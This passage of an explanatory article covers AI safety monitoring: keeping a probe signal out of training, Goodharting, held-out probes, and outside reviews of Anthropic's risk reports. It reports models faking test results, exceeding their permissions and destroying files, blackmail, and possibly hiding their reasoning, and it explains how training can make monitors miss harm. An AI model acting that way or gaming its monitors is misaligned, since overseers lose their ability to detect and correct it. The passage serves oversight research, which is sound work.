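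Steering toward calm had a different side effect in Mythos Preview, where it increased destructive actions. An operator who responds to desperation alarms by steering the agent toward calm might therefore reduce cheating but increase file deletion.

### Keeping the signal out of training

Models can be trained to lower a monitor's detection rate, so a developer who wants to rely on a monitor has to control how training uses it. Anthropic has described its own rules for this. Its risk report on Mythos Preview uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to do well on a safety test in a narrow way, so the result no longer reflects how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic notes that repeatedly adjusting the training and checking the same test can have a similar effect to training on the test itself.

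Anthropic doesn't train models directly against its deployment monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors that watch training. It also avoids training against activations or written reasoning, but it reports two exceptions, both involving reasoning. First, it trained on transcripts from earlier models and screened some of those transcripts with filters that could read the reasoning. Second, a technical error let the code that assigns rewards see Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this error affected the model, but thinks it may have changed the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. The same error affected two earlier models.

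The effects of training against a signal can also pass from one model to the next. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore follow every rule when training the current model, and that model could still inherit the effects.

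When a monitor finds a problem, Anthropic uses separate sources for final testing, comparing remedies, and training. The monitors and audits serve as the final test, and nobody tunes against them. Researchers write a small, fixed evaluation that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source that resembles neither of the other two.

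The same approach might work as follows for a desperation monitor. The monitor raises an alarm, and reviewers find that an agent faked its test results after a long series of failures. The developer writes 50 tasks that reproduce this behaviour and uses them to compare remedies. The developer trains the model on different tasks, such as office work in which the right response is to report that a request can't be met. No one looks at the monitor's scores on the new model until the developer has chosen a remedy.

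Anthropic followed a similar plan after early versions of Mythos Preview exceeded their permissions and destroyed files. It built new training tasks that penalised these behaviours. It didn't check the tasks against its evaluations or try to copy the situations where the problems had appeared. The tasks gave no reward for completing the work, because one could have encouraged the model to do the same things less visibly.

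This discipline is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedy for blackmail, and it has deliberately left some other behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the research needed to address their causes. A developer who knows about a harmful behaviour and has a probe that detects it will be tempted to train against the probe, particularly if users are being harmed. In the worked example, doing so would remove 76 of 100 harmful runs. It could be the right choice in an emergency, provided the developer stops treating that probe as evidence of safety and has another one ready.

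Anthropic's rules also leave a gap, because the company uses the tools that monitor reinforcement learning to filter transcripts for another stage of training. This selects training data by what the tools flag, though it doesn't penalise the model. If a filter catches 80 of 100 harmful transcripts, the model learns from the 20 it missed, and a monitor built from the same tool is likely to miss similar behaviour later.

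### Independent probes and a record of their use

A developer can check for this kind of damage with a second probe that was not used in training or selection. It should differ substantially from the deployed probe, since two vectors built from the same stories would probably miss many of the same runs. For example, a developer could deploy the "desperate" vector and keep task badness for testing. After training, both would score the same new set of harmful and honest runs. If only the deployed probe had lost sensitivity, the training would probably have changed the signal more than the cause of the harm. If both had, someone would have to read the missed runs to find out whether the remaining harm was of a different kind.

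A reserved probe can't be used to protect users, even if it is better than the deployed one. It also becomes less independent each time the developer changes the training in response to its results, so the developer eventually needs a new one. Testing also takes more runs when training succeeds. If harmful runs become about a quarter as common, as in the worked example, the developer needs about four times as many test runs to collect the same number of harmful ones.

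The developer should also record every choice the monitor influenced, including how many versions of the model were compared. Suppose ten versions are equally harmful and each would average 20 alarms in a test. The lowest count among the ten would typically be about 13. A developer who released that version could report a 35% reduction in alarms that would disappear on new runs. A reader who knows there were ten versions can discount the result. This takes little computing power, but every team that can see the monitor's scores must record how they used them.

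Optimising for a measure can also improve the behaviour it is meant to track. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods that raised a model's scores on publicly available safety benchmarks. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers could establish this only because they had kept some tests separate. The benchmarks also measure what a model does, whereas a desperation score is further removed from harm, so training has more room to lower the score without improving the behaviour.

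Anthropic judged the risk of Goodharting in Mythos Preview to be low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering later models, again relies on its alignment assessment to argue that severe and widespread misalignment would probably have been noticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi objects that Goodhart's law also works in subtler ways than the report allows for, because developers know what they will measure and are likely to manage it. According to thezvi, a review that Claude wrote for the report raises the same concern. The objection also applies to Anthropic's three-part separation, since the researchers who design a remedy know roughly what the final test measures.

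Outside reviewers have had little opportunity to resolve this question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers took on the work before Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators and didn't have the access to information that the announcement describes.

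Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have enough access to check for themselves how training had used the monitors. To check this, a reviewer would need the record of each use and a set of harmful runs for retesting the monitors.
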